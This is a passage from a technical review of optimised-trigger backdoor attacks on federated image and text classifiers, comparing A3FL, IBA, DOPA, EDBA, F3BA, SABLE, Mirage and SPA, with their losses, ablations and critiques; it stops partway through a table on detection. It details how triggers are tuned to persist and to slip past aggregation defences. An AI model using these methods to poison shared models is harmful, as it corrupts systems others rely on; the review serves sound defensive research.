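*A3FL* attributes the gap to two faults in earlier attacks. They fitted the trigger to one fixed model although the shared model keeps changing, and they held the malicious update so close to an honest one that little of the backdoor survived. The client cannot predict the next shared model, because it sees neither the honest clients' data nor the server's aggregation rule. A3FL has it prepare for a bad case instead. The client makes a second copy of the shared model, $w'$, and trains it to give triggered pictures their true labels, as a server might do if it knew the trigger. It then looks for a trigger that works on both models:

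$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_{w_t}(x\oplus\delta),y^*\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f_{w'}(x\oplus\delta),y^*\big)\Big],\qquad w'=\arg\min_w\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell\big(f_w(x\oplus\delta),y\big)$$

The client alternates between improving the trigger and training $w'$ to resist it. Too much of this training could make $w'$ completely resistant, which would give the trigger search conflicting objectives. The weight $\lambda$ therefore equals a constant $\lambda_0$ times the cosine similarity between $w'$ and $w_t$, so it shrinks as the two models become less similar.

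In the main experiments, the attack ran for the last 100 of 2,000 training rounds. With norm clipping and a single malicious client, A3FL succeeded on 99.75% of CIFAR-10 images, while the best of the four other attacks succeeded on 13.9%. With five malicious clients, more than 80% of triggered images still received the target label 1,000 rounds after the attack had stopped. When the attack began in the first round of training, every method did worse with one or two malicious clients. *A3FL* attributes this to the large changes a model undergoes early in training, which easily erase a backdoor.

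The unlearning term accounts for less of A3FL's advantage over CerP than the design suggests. Setting $\lambda_0$ to zero restores the common objective, which the paper calls inadequate. Yet under norm clipping, the success rates for six values of $\lambda_0$, including zero, differed by no more than half a percentage point. The term did make the backdoor last longer. With 20 malicious clients and plain averaging, both versions succeeded on every picture at the end of the attack. After 500 further rounds, the success rate was 97.7% with the term and 93.4% without it, and after 1,000 rounds it was 84.7% and 69.0%. Most of the immediate advantage must therefore come from something else, probably from dropping CerP's limits on the update and on how far the trigger may move from its starting pattern.

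### A different perturbation for each picture

CerP and A3FL apply one pattern to every picture. IBA, the "irreversible backdoor attack", instead trains a generator $G$, as FTA does, that computes a new perturbation from each picture it receives. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *IBA*, define the triggered picture as

$$T(x)=x+G(x),\qquad\|G(x)\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the most by which any one pixel value may change. The attack has two phases. In the first, the malicious client sends ordinary honest updates while its generator learns to fool its own trained copy of the model. Once 85% of the altered pictures get the target label, the client starts to train its copy on clean and altered pictures together and to send poisoned updates. It retrains the generator from time to time so that it keeps up with the shared model.

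The limit $\epsilon$ starts large and shrinks, because a generator held to a small limit depends heavily on details of the model that change from round to round. Nguyen and colleagues start at 0.3 and aim for 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the final limit is about 13 levels out of 255, close to the 16 allowed in the hidden-patch attacks. But at their reported decay rate of 0.1% a round, reaching 0.05 would take about 1,800 rounds. In their persistence tests the attacker left after 200 or 400 rounds, when the limit by their formula would still be at least 0.2, or 51 levels. Unless they tested with a tighter limit, these triggers could have been plainly visible.

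IBA succeeded on 87% of CIFAR-10 images, 94% of Tiny ImageNet images and 99% of MNIST images with plain averaging and one malicious client in every tenth round. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federations without a central server, found IBA harder to stop than A3FL. IBA's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.5% to 83.2% in the 250 rounds after the attacker left, while the rate for DBA, which splits a fixed pattern into four pieces, fell from 69.6% to 42.6%.

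That comparison does not isolate the trigger's effect, because in the persistence test IBA also confined its changes to weights that honest training rarely moves, so that later updates would overwrite less of the backdoor. DBA did not restrict its changes this way. When Nguyen and colleagues combined IBA with Neurotoxin, an older attack that chooses rarely changed weights differently, the backdoor faded faster. Some of IBA's persistence therefore comes from which weights the client changes.

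Nguyen and colleagues argue that IBA's trigger barely changes a picture's position in latent space, their term for feature space, because the perturbation is small. As evidence, they present heat maps of the parts of a picture the model relies on, which look nearly the same with and without the trigger. The maps show that the model relies on similar regions in both cases, but the features must still change, because they are the last layer's only input and its output changes. As the two-pixel example of feature collision showed, a small change in pixels can produce a large change in $\phi$.

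### Varied clients, and a trigger without a target

A3FL prepares the trigger for one hostile model. DOPA ("divergent optimization path attack") prepares it for several ordinary ones. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, assume an attacker with a single client. It makes $m$ copies of the shared model and trains each briefly on a different part of its own data and at a different learning rate, to imitate honest clients whose data differ. The trigger then minimises the average loss over the copies:

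$$\min_\delta\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(f_{w_j}(x\oplus\delta),\,y^*\big)$$

Each copy yields a gradient $g_j$, the direction in which the trigger would have to change to work less well on that copy. The client combines the gradients, moves the trigger the opposite way, and takes a longer step when the copies agree. Qin and colleagues measure agreement by

$$C=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\cos(g_i,g_j)\big)$$

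Negative cosines count as zero, so a conflict adds nothing to the step. With three copies and pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, $C$ is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or about 0.43.

The attack lasted 50 rounds, and the server drew ten of 100 clients in each, so the malicious client would take part about five times on average. On CIFAR-10 with mildly uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9) and plain averaging, DOPA succeeded on 100% of images and A3FL on 99.2%. With very uneven data (0.1), DOPA still succeeded on 99.99%, but A3FL on only 17.0%. Simulating varied clients therefore seems to help when the real clients' data differs widely.

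The size of that difference is uncertain, because Qin and colleagues ran everything with one random seed. With about five chances to attack, the result may depend heavily on which rounds the server happens to pick. *A3FL* reports that, on similarly uneven data and under norm clipping, its method succeeded on more than 60% of pictures, compared with 13% in Qin and colleagues' test, although its attack lasted twice as long and came after 1,900 rounds of training. The simulation is also limited because all the copies learn from one client's data, and when data are very uneven, that client may hold few examples of most classes. Qin and colleagues showed that varying the learning rate spreads out the simulated updates, much as uneven data spread out real ones, but they did not show that the simulated updates point in the same directions as those of real clients.

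They also varied the number of copies, using a deliberately under-trained trigger against a defence that adds random noise to the updates. The backdoor lasted longest with five copies. With two it faded early, which they attribute to too little variety. It also lasted less long with ten than with five, perhaps because the gradients conflicted too much. The main experiments used three copies.

In all these objectives the trigger raises the score of the target class. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that such a trigger merely pushes pictures across the model's existing boundaries, which ties the backdoor to the main task and lets honest updates dilute it. Their method, called EDBA, leaves the target class out of the trigger step:

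$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta\;\sum_x\cos\big(f_{w_t}(x+\delta),\,f_{w_t}(x)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the vector of raw class scores, before the model converts them into probabilities. The trigger step searches for a trigger that turns this vector as far as possible from its original direction. Suppose a clean picture has scores (4, 1, 0). The opposite vector, (−4, −1, 0), favours the third class. A picture with scores (0, 1, 4) has the opposite (0, −1, −4), which favours the first. The trigger step therefore has no fixed target class, and the client has to teach its copy of the model the target label afterwards by ordinary training on triggered pictures. Wang and colleagues describe the two steps together as a min-max problem, although they optimise different quantities, with the trigger step using similarity of scores and the training step using classification loss.

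With one malicious client in every tenth round and uneven data, EDBA succeeded on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 90.9% of Tiny ImageNet pictures. It did not beat A3FL on success rate. On CIFAR-10, with no defence and with six defences, A3FL stayed at or above 99.95% and EDBA at or above 99.75%, even though Wang and colleagues write that defences easily degrade A3FL. Their case for EDBA therefore depends on how long the backdoor lasts. After the attackers left at round 400, its success rate stayed high for more than 1,000 rounds, while the backdoors of BadNets and Neurotoxin, which both use fixed patterns, faded. Adding EDBA's trigger step to A3FL was a more useful test, and it made the backdoor take hold faster and keep a higher success rate.

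A client cannot adjust words in small steps, so for text Wang and colleagues use a fixed set of rare words as the trigger and optimise only their positions. They replace each word of the input in turn with a placeholder and choose the positions where this changes the model's output most. On Yelp reviews, the attack's success rate reached nearly 100% after a few malicious updates.

### Size, limits, timing and sharing

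The attacks differ in several choices at once, which makes it hard to credit a result to any one of them.

| Attack | Models used to optimise the trigger | Form of the trigger | Several attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CerP | Current shared model | Starting pattern, with an L2 limit on changes to it | Tune one trigger on all their data |
| A3FL | Shared model and a copy trained to unlearn the trigger | Small square | All use a trigger computed by one of them |
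| IBA | Attacker's own trained copy | New perturbation for each picture, with an L∞ limit | Average their generators |
| DOPA | Several simulated clients | Small square | Designed for one attacker |
| EDBA | Current shared model, without a target class | Pattern added to the picture | No sharing described |

Patch size mattered little for A3FL, which suggests that an optimised trigger doesn't need many pixels. The paper tested squares from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10 pixels, or 0.9% to 9.8% of a CIFAR-10 image. Larger squares generally worked better, but under norm clipping the best and worst success rates were only 1.75 points apart. The gap was wider under CRFL, a stronger defence that also adds noise, but it disappeared once five or more clients were malicious.

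IBA limits the perturbation by its L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, rather than its L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes. Changing all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.05 gives a sum of squares of 7.68, so an L2 limit that allows this would also allow the attacker to change seven values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the L∞ limit because it spreads the trigger over the whole picture. A concentrated change would look like a patch, and Neural Cleanse, a defence that inspects the finished model, searches for small patches that send every picture to one class. The reasoning is sound for that defence, but they did not test it by training the same generator under an L2 limit. They compared IBA with DBA's patches, which differ from it in many other ways. CerP uses an L2 limit to restrict how far the trigger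 may move from its starting pattern, but does not require the pattern itself to be faint.

The attacks also recompute the trigger at different times. CerP and A3FL recompute it in every round that includes a malicious client. IBA updates its trigger generator every 20 to 50 rounds, and because the malicious client trains the generator privately, it can do so even in rounds when the server has not selected that client. EDBA computes a new trigger but keeps the old one unless the two differ by more than a set amount. *ShadowFPT* (2026), which attacks federations whose clients train only a prompt (a small set of learned inputs to the model), readjusts its trigger each round to the current shared prompt. Constant recomputing fits the trigger better to the latest model, but the shared model then learns from a series of slightly different triggers. CerP's ablation comes closest to testing the timing,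 but it compared only tuning in every round with no tuning, so it does not show which interval is best.

When several clients attack, CerP, A3FL and IBA all give them the same trigger or generator. In their review, Lian and colleagues class Lyu's attack among those that coordinate the clients' updates without splitting the trigger. In one of their experiments with fixed patches and scaled updates, a single attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 percentage points of four attackers. Nobody has compared a shared optimised trigger with separate ones for each attacker.

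Clients with the same trigger tend to send similar updates, so CerP adds a penalty on similarity. The penalty should help against FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. On the loan records, however, the attack got past FoolsGold because of the tuned trigger rather than the penalty. Lyu and colleagues found that removing the penalty lowered the attack's success under FoolsGold only from 99.97% to 99.96%, while removing the tuning lowered it to zero.

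### Triggers that work on a clean model

In some of Qin and colleagues' runs, Krum rejected every malicious update, so the shared model learned nothing from the attacker, but the trigger still worked on 40% to 50% of pictures. To check this, they applied a finished trigger to a separate model that honest clients had trained from scratch, which had 92.2% accuracy on clean pictures. With the trigger added, that model gave the target label to 50.4% of pictures. For about half the pictures, DOPA had come close to the case that Lyu and colleagues thought hard to reach, in which a clean model already gives the target label when the trigger is present.

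DOPA's trigger acted as a universal adversarial perturbation on these pictures, exploiting a weakness that honest clients' training had left in the model. The 42.8% success rate that Qin and colleagues report under Krum with mildly uneven data may therefore not involve a backdoor. The same effect could inflate measures of persistence, because if the weakness came from honest training, further honest training has no poisoned weights to overwrite.

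The result did not carry over to Tiny ImageNet, where DOPA's success rate under Krum was 0.88%. Measuring how much of an optimised trigger's success comes from poisoning therefore requires testing the finished trigger on an unpoisoned model, for each model and dataset.

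## Federated attacks that optimise feature representations directly

Some federated attackers include a picture's features in the loss, whereas tuning a trigger to raise the target class's score changes those features only indirectly. These attackers use either a push loss, which moves a triggered picture's features away from those of the same picture without the trigger, or a pull loss, which moves them towards the features of genuine target-class pictures.

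Suppose a network computes two features, with a clean picture of a cat at (1, 0) and the target class, birds, clustered around (0, 1). A pull loss is lowest when the triggered cat reaches (0, 1). A push loss is lower at (−1, 0) than at (0, 1), because the squared distance from the clean cat is 4 instead of 2, even though there are no birds nearby. Pushing alone should therefore produce a separate group of triggered pictures, which detectors based on latent separability rely on, and pulling should avoid this. In practice, attackers who push also train the model to give triggered pictures the target label, which can move their features towards the birds.

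### Pushing away from the clean picture

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) introduces F3BA, whose trigger search only pushes the features of triggered inputs away from those of clean inputs. Before training the model, the malicious client edits some of its weights directly. The client first looks for the weights that the ordinary task seems to need least. It multiplies each weight by the amount it has changed since the last shared model, which gives a positive product if the weight has been moving away from zero and a negative one if it has been shrinking. It then picks the 1% of weights in each layer with the lowest products. In the first layer, it flips the sign of each chosen weight whose sign differs from that of the trigger pixel in the same position. For example, if the trigger's pixels are 1, −1 and 1 and the weights are 0.2, 0.3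 and −0.1, the weighted sum is −0.2. Flipping the last two weights raises it to 0.6.

The client also adjusts the trigger to widen the difference it makes:

$$\max_\delta\;\sum_x\big\|\phi^{(1)}(x\oplus\delta)-\phi^{(1)}(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $\phi^{(1)}$ is the output of the first layer, not the feature vector that feeds the last layer. After flipping weights in the later layers in the same way, the client trains its copy of the model on clean pictures with their true labels and triggered pictures with the target label. This is the first step that uses the target class. EDBA's trigger search also ignores the target class, but it changes the final class scores, whereas F3BA's changes the first layer's output. Since F3BA's trigger does not favour the target class before training, training has to create the whole link between them. This may be why F3BA was slow to work on the shared model in *A3FL*'s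 comparison.

Fang and Chen tested the parts of the attack under CRFL, a defence that clips the shared model and adds noise to it. After 100 rounds, most of the gain over training alone came from optimising the trigger. On CIFAR-10, training alone gave a success rate of 84.5%, adding weight flipping raised it to 85.6%, and also optimising the trigger raised it to 98.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, the rates were 65.5%, 67.5% and 99.9%. Flipping had mattered more after 50 rounds, when it added about 21 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet, so it mainly made the backdoor effective sooner. The test did not include a trigger optimised for the target class's score, so it cannot show that optimising for features works better than this usual objective.

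Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, use a push loss to train the model and leave the trigger alone. In their attack, SABLE, the trigger is a realistic change to the scene, such as sunglasses on a face or a small blue hat above a stop sign. An image-editing model adds it to ordinary photographs, and the attacker cannot tune the result pixel by pixel. The malicious client therefore has two versions of the same photograph, $x$ and $\tilde x$, which share the person, pose and background and differ mainly in the trigger. For each pair it adds to its loss

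$$\max\big(0,\;m-\|\phi_w(\tilde x)-\phi_w(x)\|^2\big)$$

where $m$ is a margin. If $m$ is 4, a pair whose features are a squared distance of 1 apart adds 3 to the loss, and a pair at 4 or more adds nothing. The pairing helps the model learn which change in features belongs to the trigger and which belongs to a different face or background. The rest of the loss rewards true labels on clean pictures and the target label on triggered ones, and penalises the average squared change in the weights. SABLE shows that an attack can optimise features without optimising its trigger.

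The hair-colour test used eight clients, two of them malicious, and all eight took part in every round. The attackers wanted the model to label triggered faces "black hair". Under plain averaging with a ResNet-18 network, SABLE succeeded on 81.3% of triggered faces, compared with 77.2% for ordinary backdoor training. The standard deviations were 6.3 and 4.8 points, so the difference may be noise. With a VGG-16 network, the two rates were almost equal, at 91.7% and 91.6%. The gap was much wider under MultiKrum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one, where SABLE succeeded on 84.5% of triggered faces and ordinary training on 52.1%. However, accuracy on clean faces was 79.5% with SABLE and 89.9% without it.

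Ordinary training also lacked SABLE's penalty on weight changes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the push loss. Herath and colleagues tested that effect more directly by varying the push loss's coefficient under another defence, Trimmed Mean, which discards extreme values of each model weight before averaging. The success rate rose as they increased the coefficient from very small to moderate values and fell when they increased it further. Some pushing therefore seems to help, but too much interferes with the rest of the loss.

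### Pulling towards the target class

Qiao and colleagues describe FTA as giving triggered pictures the hidden features of the target class, but no term in their loss measures those features. The generator $g_\xi$, which computes a new perturbation for each picture, solves

$$\min_\xi\;\sum_x\ell\big(f_{w_t}(x+g_\xi(x)),\,y^*\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|g_\xi(x)\|_2\le\epsilon$$

FTA uses the common objective of raising the target class's score, with an L2 limit on the perturbation, so by objective it belongs with IBA and A3FL. Its loss does not measure whether a triggered image's features move closer to those of the target class, so this has to be tested. One of the goals Qiao and colleagues list is for the triggered image's features to resemble those of its own clean version, which the loss does not measure either.

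Their argument for why such a pull would hide the attack is still useful. A fixed square gives a picture features that no clean picture has, so the convolutional layers must learn to detect them and the last layers must learn to map them to the target label. Both changes show up in the client's update. If the triggered picture already has the features of a bird, the last layers classify it as a bird without learning anything new, and the update can stay closer to an honest client's.

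Qiao and colleagues plotted the features of 1,000 clean images and 100 triggered ones using t-SNE, a method that maps feature vectors to two dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. The triggered images formed a group clearly apart from the target class when the trigger was a fixed square, but overlapped with that class under FTA. FTA's updates were also closer to honest updates in both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. An attacker can therefore get overlapping features without explicitly optimising for them.

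The overlap requires a large enough perturbation. As Qiao and colleagues tightened the limit $\epsilon$ on its size, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, fell close to zero. They judged a limit of 2 invisible to people on colour photographs, but people could still see the added noise on the black-and-white datasets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the generator spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, a perturbation at this limit changes each value by 0.036, or about 9 levels out of 255.

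Mirage, an attack designed for several rivals who do not cooperate, includes a loss on features. In *Infighting in the Dark*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) first put three independent attackers with different target classes into one federation and had each use ordinary backdoor training on CIFAR-10. The average success rate was 31.9%, with a gap of 88 percentage points between the best and worst attacker, so one backdoor worked and the other two hardly did. They attribute this to all three attackers' triggered images landing in much the same region outside the real classes, to which the model can attach only one label.

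Each Mirage attacker avoids the conflict by moving its triggered pictures into its own target class. It freezes the shared model's feature layers and trains a small detector $D$ on top of them to tell genuine target-class pictures from triggered pictures of other classes. Then it adjusts the trigger to fool the detector:

$$\min_\delta\;\sum_x\Big[\ell_D\big(D(\phi(x\oplus\delta)),\,1\big)+\ell\big(f_{w_t}(x\oplus\delta),\,y^*\big)+\cos\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(x\oplus\delta)\big)\Big]$$

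A detector output of 1 means "genuine member of the target class", so minimising the $\ell_D$ term moves the triggered picture's features towards that class. Minimising the cosine term moves them away from the features of the clean version. After alternating between retraining the detector and improving the trigger, the attacker trains its copy of the model in the ordinary way. Mirage optimises the trigger against a discriminator, whereas Tan and Shokri optimise the classifier's weights against one.

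Li and colleagues added the push because fooling the detector left many triggered images at the edge of the target class, where changes to the model could move them outside it. The ordinary classification loss determines where the features should go, because the cosine term does not. Mirage worked much better with these two terms than without them, but Li and colleagues removed both at once, so the classification loss alone might account for the difference.

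With all its terms, Mirage gave the three attackers an average success rate of about 99%. A3FL averaged 99.5%, although its triggered images formed tight groups outside the target classes on the t-SNE map. Rival backdoors can therefore coexist if each has its own region, whether or not that region belongs to a real class. Zhu and colleagues, whose team shares three members with Li's, report the same averages for the four other attacks but 95.6% for A3FL, so it is uncertain how much advantage, if any, Mirage has over A3FL here.

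### Averaging triggers under the name of features

The term "feature aggregation" suggests another attack of this kind, but it refers to something else. In Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, the malicious clients average their triggers. Each client computes one trigger $\delta_l$ for every class $l$, using only its own pictures of that class and leaving their labels unchanged:

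$$\min_{\delta_l}\;\sum_{x\in\text{class }l}\ell\big(f_w(x+\delta_l),\,l\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_l\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

A trigger that makes ships look even more like ships to the model should also make a cat look like a ship. The clients average their versions of the trigger $\delta_l$, weighted by how many pictures each holds, share the result, and repeat. Hao and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the best trigger, but the proof assumes that each client's loss is strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A deep network's loss, as a function of its input, generally doesn't have this shape.

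The ten CIFAR-10 triggers had an average success rate of 88.8% when 30% of the clients were malicious, each pixel could change by at most 16 levels out of 255, and poisoning began at round 200 of 500. When Hao and colleagues applied the same triggers to a separate model trained without poisoned data, the average was still 77.4%, so poisoning accounted for only about 11 points. Even without poisoning, the triggers worked as universal adversarial perturbations, as DOPA's did in part.

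### How SPA works

SPA trains both the model and the trigger with losses computed on features. When the server selects the malicious client, the client keeps a frozen copy of the shared model and searches for a trigger. It then trains its own copy of the model to respond to that trigger.

The trigger search starts from a random perturbation and combines two losses. One is the usual cross-entropy loss on the frozen model:

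$$L_{\text{enhance}}=-\frac{1}{|D_a|}\sum_{x\in D_a}\log p_{w_t}\big(y^*\mid x\oplus\delta\big)$$

where $D_a$ is the client's data and $p_{w_t}$ is the probability that the shared model gives to the target class. Zhu and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but minimising that version would drive the target's probability towards zero. The frozen model has not yet learned any backdoor from this client in the current round, so the search looks for a weakness that is already there.

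The other loss, the consistency constraint, limits what the trigger may do to genuine pictures of the target class. For two feature vectors $a$ and $b$, it uses the projection distance

$$s(a,b)=\Big\|a-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\,b\Big\|_2$$

The distance $s(a, b)$ is the length of the part of $a$ that is perpendicular to $b$. If $a$ is (3, 4) and $b$ is (6, 8), the distance is zero because the vectors point the same way. If $b$ is (4, 3), the distance is 1.4. The constraint averages $s\big(\phi(x'),\phi(x'\oplus\delta)\big)$ over the client's target-class pictures $x'$. A trigger that satisfies it can strengthen these pictures' features but should not change their direction. Zhu and colleagues prefer this constraint to a fixed limit on pixel changes because it adapts to each new shared model. It does not guarantee that people will miss the trigger, since it measures features and not pixels.

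Once it has a trigger, the client trains its copy of the model, with weights $w$, to minimise

$$L_{\text{align}}+\lambda L_{\text{utility}}$$

The alignment loss is the distance between the features of triggered images and those of genuine target-class images. The utility loss is the distance between the features that the client's copy and the frozen model compute for the same clean images. Li and colleagues had avoided direct alignment because they feared it would disturb the relations among clean classes. The utility loss is meant to prevent this by keeping clean features in place while the alignment loss moves the triggered ones.

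Training can bring the features of triggered cats and genuine birds together by moving either set. The paper's main formula for $L_{\text{align}}$ allows both to move, because it takes both sets of features from the model being trained. Its step-by-step algorithm takes the birds' features from the frozen model, so only the cats' features can move. The difference matters because moving the birds' features could make the model worse at classifying the target class. In a check on CIFAR-10, the clean and backdoored models differed by only three in the number of target-class test pictures they classified correctly, out of 1,000, so the backdoor did little harm to the target class in practice.

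Neither training loss contains a label. If the client reads the features just before the last layer, as is usual, the losses don't depend on that layer, so training changes only the earlier ones. An honest client's last layer does change, so a server that inspects layers separately might detect SPA from a last layer that changes unusually little.

### Sliced Wasserstein distance

Alignment needs a way to measure how far one group of feature vectors is from another. The Wasserstein distance treats each group as a heap of sand and measures how far the sand has to travel to turn one heap into the other, using the best possible plan. Finding that plan is expensive when the vectors have hundreds of entries, but easy on a line, where it is enough to sort both groups and match smallest with smallest. The sliced version therefore projects both groups onto $S$ random directions, sorts the projections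 and averages the results. In its usual form it is

$$\mathrm{SW}(P,Q)=\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\int_0^1\big|P_s(z)-Q_s(z)\big|^2\,dz\Big)^{1/2}$$

where $P_s(z)$ is the value below which a share $z$ of group $P$ falls in direction $s$.

For example, suppose two bird images have features (0, 1) and (2, 1), and two triggered cat images have features (0, 0) and (2, 0). In the horizontal direction, both groups have the values 0 and 2, so the difference is zero. In the vertical direction, the birds are both at 1 and the cats both at 0, so the average squared difference is 1. The mean over the two directions is 0.5, and the distance is its square root, about 0.71. Moving each cat's features up by 1 reduces the distance to zero.

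A simpler loss would average the squared distance over every pair of a cat and a bird. When the two groups coincide, that average is 2, because each cat is also compared with the bird at the other end. If both cats move to the midpoint, (1, 1), the average falls to 1. Minimising this loss therefore packs the triggered pictures into a tight clump in the middle of the class, which a detector might notice. The sliced distance is zero when the groups coincide and 0.71 at the midpoint, so minimising it spreads the triggered pictures out like the real class.

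This advantage depends on comparing whole groups. SPA's formula instead averages the distance over pairs of single pictures. For a single pair, the sliced distance taken over many directions depends only on how far apart the two vectors are, so an implementation that followed the formula literally would lose most of what distinguishes the method from ordinary distance.

Zhu and colleagues compared four distances on CIFAR-10 with the rest of SPA in place. Sliced Wasserstein distance gave a success rate of 99.91%, cosine similarity 94.58% and an Lp norm (L2, according to the text) 88.79%. KL divergence, which measures how one probability distribution differs from another, gave 69.37% and also lowered clean accuracy from 92.55% to 87.73%. Zhu and colleagues attribute these results to its need for accurate density estimates, which are hard to get in high-dimensional spaces. The choice of distance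 matters if these figures are typical, but the comparison includes only one figure for each distance and no measure of spread, and the server selected the single malicious client only about ten times.

### What alignment contributes

The CIFAR-10 ablation used the same conditions, with 100 clients, ten per round, and an attack from round 2,000 to round 2,100. The last row, taken from the paper's main comparison, shows ordinary backdoor training with a fixed trigger.

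| Losses used | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 80.76% | 17.94% |
| Alignment and trigger search | 81.85% | 59.52% |
| Alignment, trigger search and consistency | 83.54% | 56.72% |
| Alignment and utility | 89.22% | 68.05% |
| Alignment, utility and trigger search | 91.04% | 94.37% |
| All four | 92.55% | 99.91% |
| Ordinary training, fixed trigger | 92.21% | 67.03% |

Alignment alone performed poorly because nothing constrained the clean features. Clean accuracy was almost 12 points lower than with full SPA, and triggered inputs had no stable target-class features to align with. With the utility loss, alignment reached a success rate of 68.05%, only one point above ordinary training, and clean accuracy still fell by about three points. The trigger search produced the largest gain, raising the success rate to 94.37%. The consistency constraint added another 5.5 points when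 combined with the utility loss, but slightly lowered the success rate without it.

Results on other datasets also suggest that alignment adds little to a fixed trigger. With a fixed pattern blended over the whole picture, alignment and utility gave 65.3% on CIFAR-100 and 90.2% on German traffic signs, compared with 71.3% and 98.7% for ordinary training. The two sets of experiments may not have used identical triggers. Zhu and colleagues argue that a fixed pattern conflicts with the target class's natural features, and that forcing the two together can distort the class. A fixed patch did even worse on CIFAR-10, at 54.0%, but an optimised patch reached 97.9%, within about two points of an optimised pattern over the whole picture.

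Every version in the ablation includes alignment, so the ablation doesn't show whether an attacker with a good trigger still needs alignment. The nearest comparison is A3FL, which optimises a trigger and then trains with ordinary labels. In the same setting, it succeeded on 98.86% of pictures, compared with 99.91% for SPA. SPA also kept its success rate above 98% against each of the six defences in the paper, and alignment may matter more there than under plain averaging. But without a figure for the finished trigger on an unpoisoned model, it is unclear how much of SPA's success comes from a backdoor.

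SPA also needs genuine pictures of the target class for both alignment and consistency, and a client with very uneven data may have few. Zhu and colleagues found success rates of at least 99% on all three datasets for Dirichlet parameters from 0.5 to 1,000. They attribute this to the trigger search, which brings triggered pictures close enough to the target class that a few examples suffice. They did not test values as low as 0.1, where A3FL did badly in the DOPA tests.

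### Where the triggered features end up

The feature maps do not fit well with the idea that the form of the loss determines how visible a backdoor is. If it did, SABLE's triggered pictures would stand apart from the target class and SPA's would mix with it. Herath and colleagues plotted features with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, and found that more of SABLE's triggered faces overlapped with the target class or clustered close to it than under ordinary training. The push separated each face from its clean version, and the classification loss moved it to the target class. However, that map came from the MultiKrum experiment, where SABLE also succeeded far more often. A model that assigns the target label to more triggered faces will naturally place more of them near that class, with or without a push.

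In one set of maps for SPA, triggered pictures fall well inside the target class when the consistency constraint limits the trigger, but at the edge of the class when a limit on pixel changes is used instead. In another comparison, Zhu and colleagues describe SPA's triggered pictures as close to the target class, and much closer than those of an ordinary backdoor, though they still form a separate cluster.

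Two-dimensional maps are also weak evidence for overlap. They distort the distances between groups, so groups that overlap in a map may be easy to separate in the original space. A linear classifier like the one Qi and colleagues trained to tell poisoned from clean features would give better evidence about latent separability in SPA and SABLE.

The server receives only model updates, and an attack that manipulates features need not produce a conspicuous update. Fang and Chen tracked how many weights were reversed by Robust LR, a defence that reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction. The defence reversed about as many weights under F3BA as with plain federated averaging, and far fewer than under DBA. F3BA changes few weights and penalises distance from the shared model. These choices probably affect the update more than does the direction in which the trigger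 moves the features.

### Do entangled backdoors last longer?

Zhu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues give opposite reasons for why backdoors with fixed triggers fade. Zhu's team argues that ordinary training makes the backdoor a separate task with its own features, and that its unusual updates are diluted by those from honest clients. Entangling the triggered features with those of the target class should, on this account, let honest clients' training preserve the backdoor. Wang's team argues that the backdoor fades because it is tied too closely to the main task, and EDBA tries to loosen that tie.

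Fixed-trigger backdoors do fade, but both accounts predict this, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. The two teams may also mean different things by a close connection. SPA acts on feature vectors and EDBA on class scores, and a trigger could change the scores greatly while leaving its features near a real class.

Neither Zhu's team nor Li's measured how entangled a backdoor was and related that to its lifespan. Zhu's team let three malicious clients attack between rounds 2,000 and 2,100 and continued training to round 3,000. SPA's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack. Most of the other backdoors faded quickly, but A3FL lasted about as long as SPA. According to the same paper, A3FL's triggered features lie outside the target class, so its durability didn't depend on entanglement. Li's team also found that Mirage and A3FL lasted about equally long.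 Zhu's team objects that A3FL needs much more computation, but this doesn't explain why it lasts.

Wang and colleagues also measured attack success over time, and EDBA's backdoor lasted longer than fixed-pattern ones. This result supports their method more than their explanation, because the trigger step changes both the trigger and the relation between the tasks. How long SPA and EDBA last cannot be compared, because the two teams attacked at different stages of training and did not test the attacks against each other.

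SPA, Mirage, A3FL and EDBA all recompute their triggers on the shared model, which could explain why their backdoors last even if entanglement plays no part. Testing this for SPA would require keeping the optimised trigger, training the malicious copy of the model once with alignment and once with ordinary labels, and measuring how long each backdoor lasts after the attack ends. SPA's ablation stops at round 2,100, when the attack ends, so it does not measure durability.

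## What theory predicts about detection

A backdoor can leave traces in five places: the pictures a client trains on, the update it sends, the features a model computes, the finished model, and the pictures the model later classifies. Different people can inspect each place, and an optimised trigger should help the attacker more in some than in others.

| Place | Who can inspect it | What a fixed pixel pattern leaves | What an optimised trigger should change |
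|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | The client | The same stamp on many pictures, usually with false labels | Nothing that the server could notice |
| Client updates | The server, unless encryption hides them | Large changes that link new features to the target label | Smaller changes, more like an honest client's |
| Features | Anyone who has the model and some triggered pictures | A separate group | Overlap with the target class, if the trigger matches its features |
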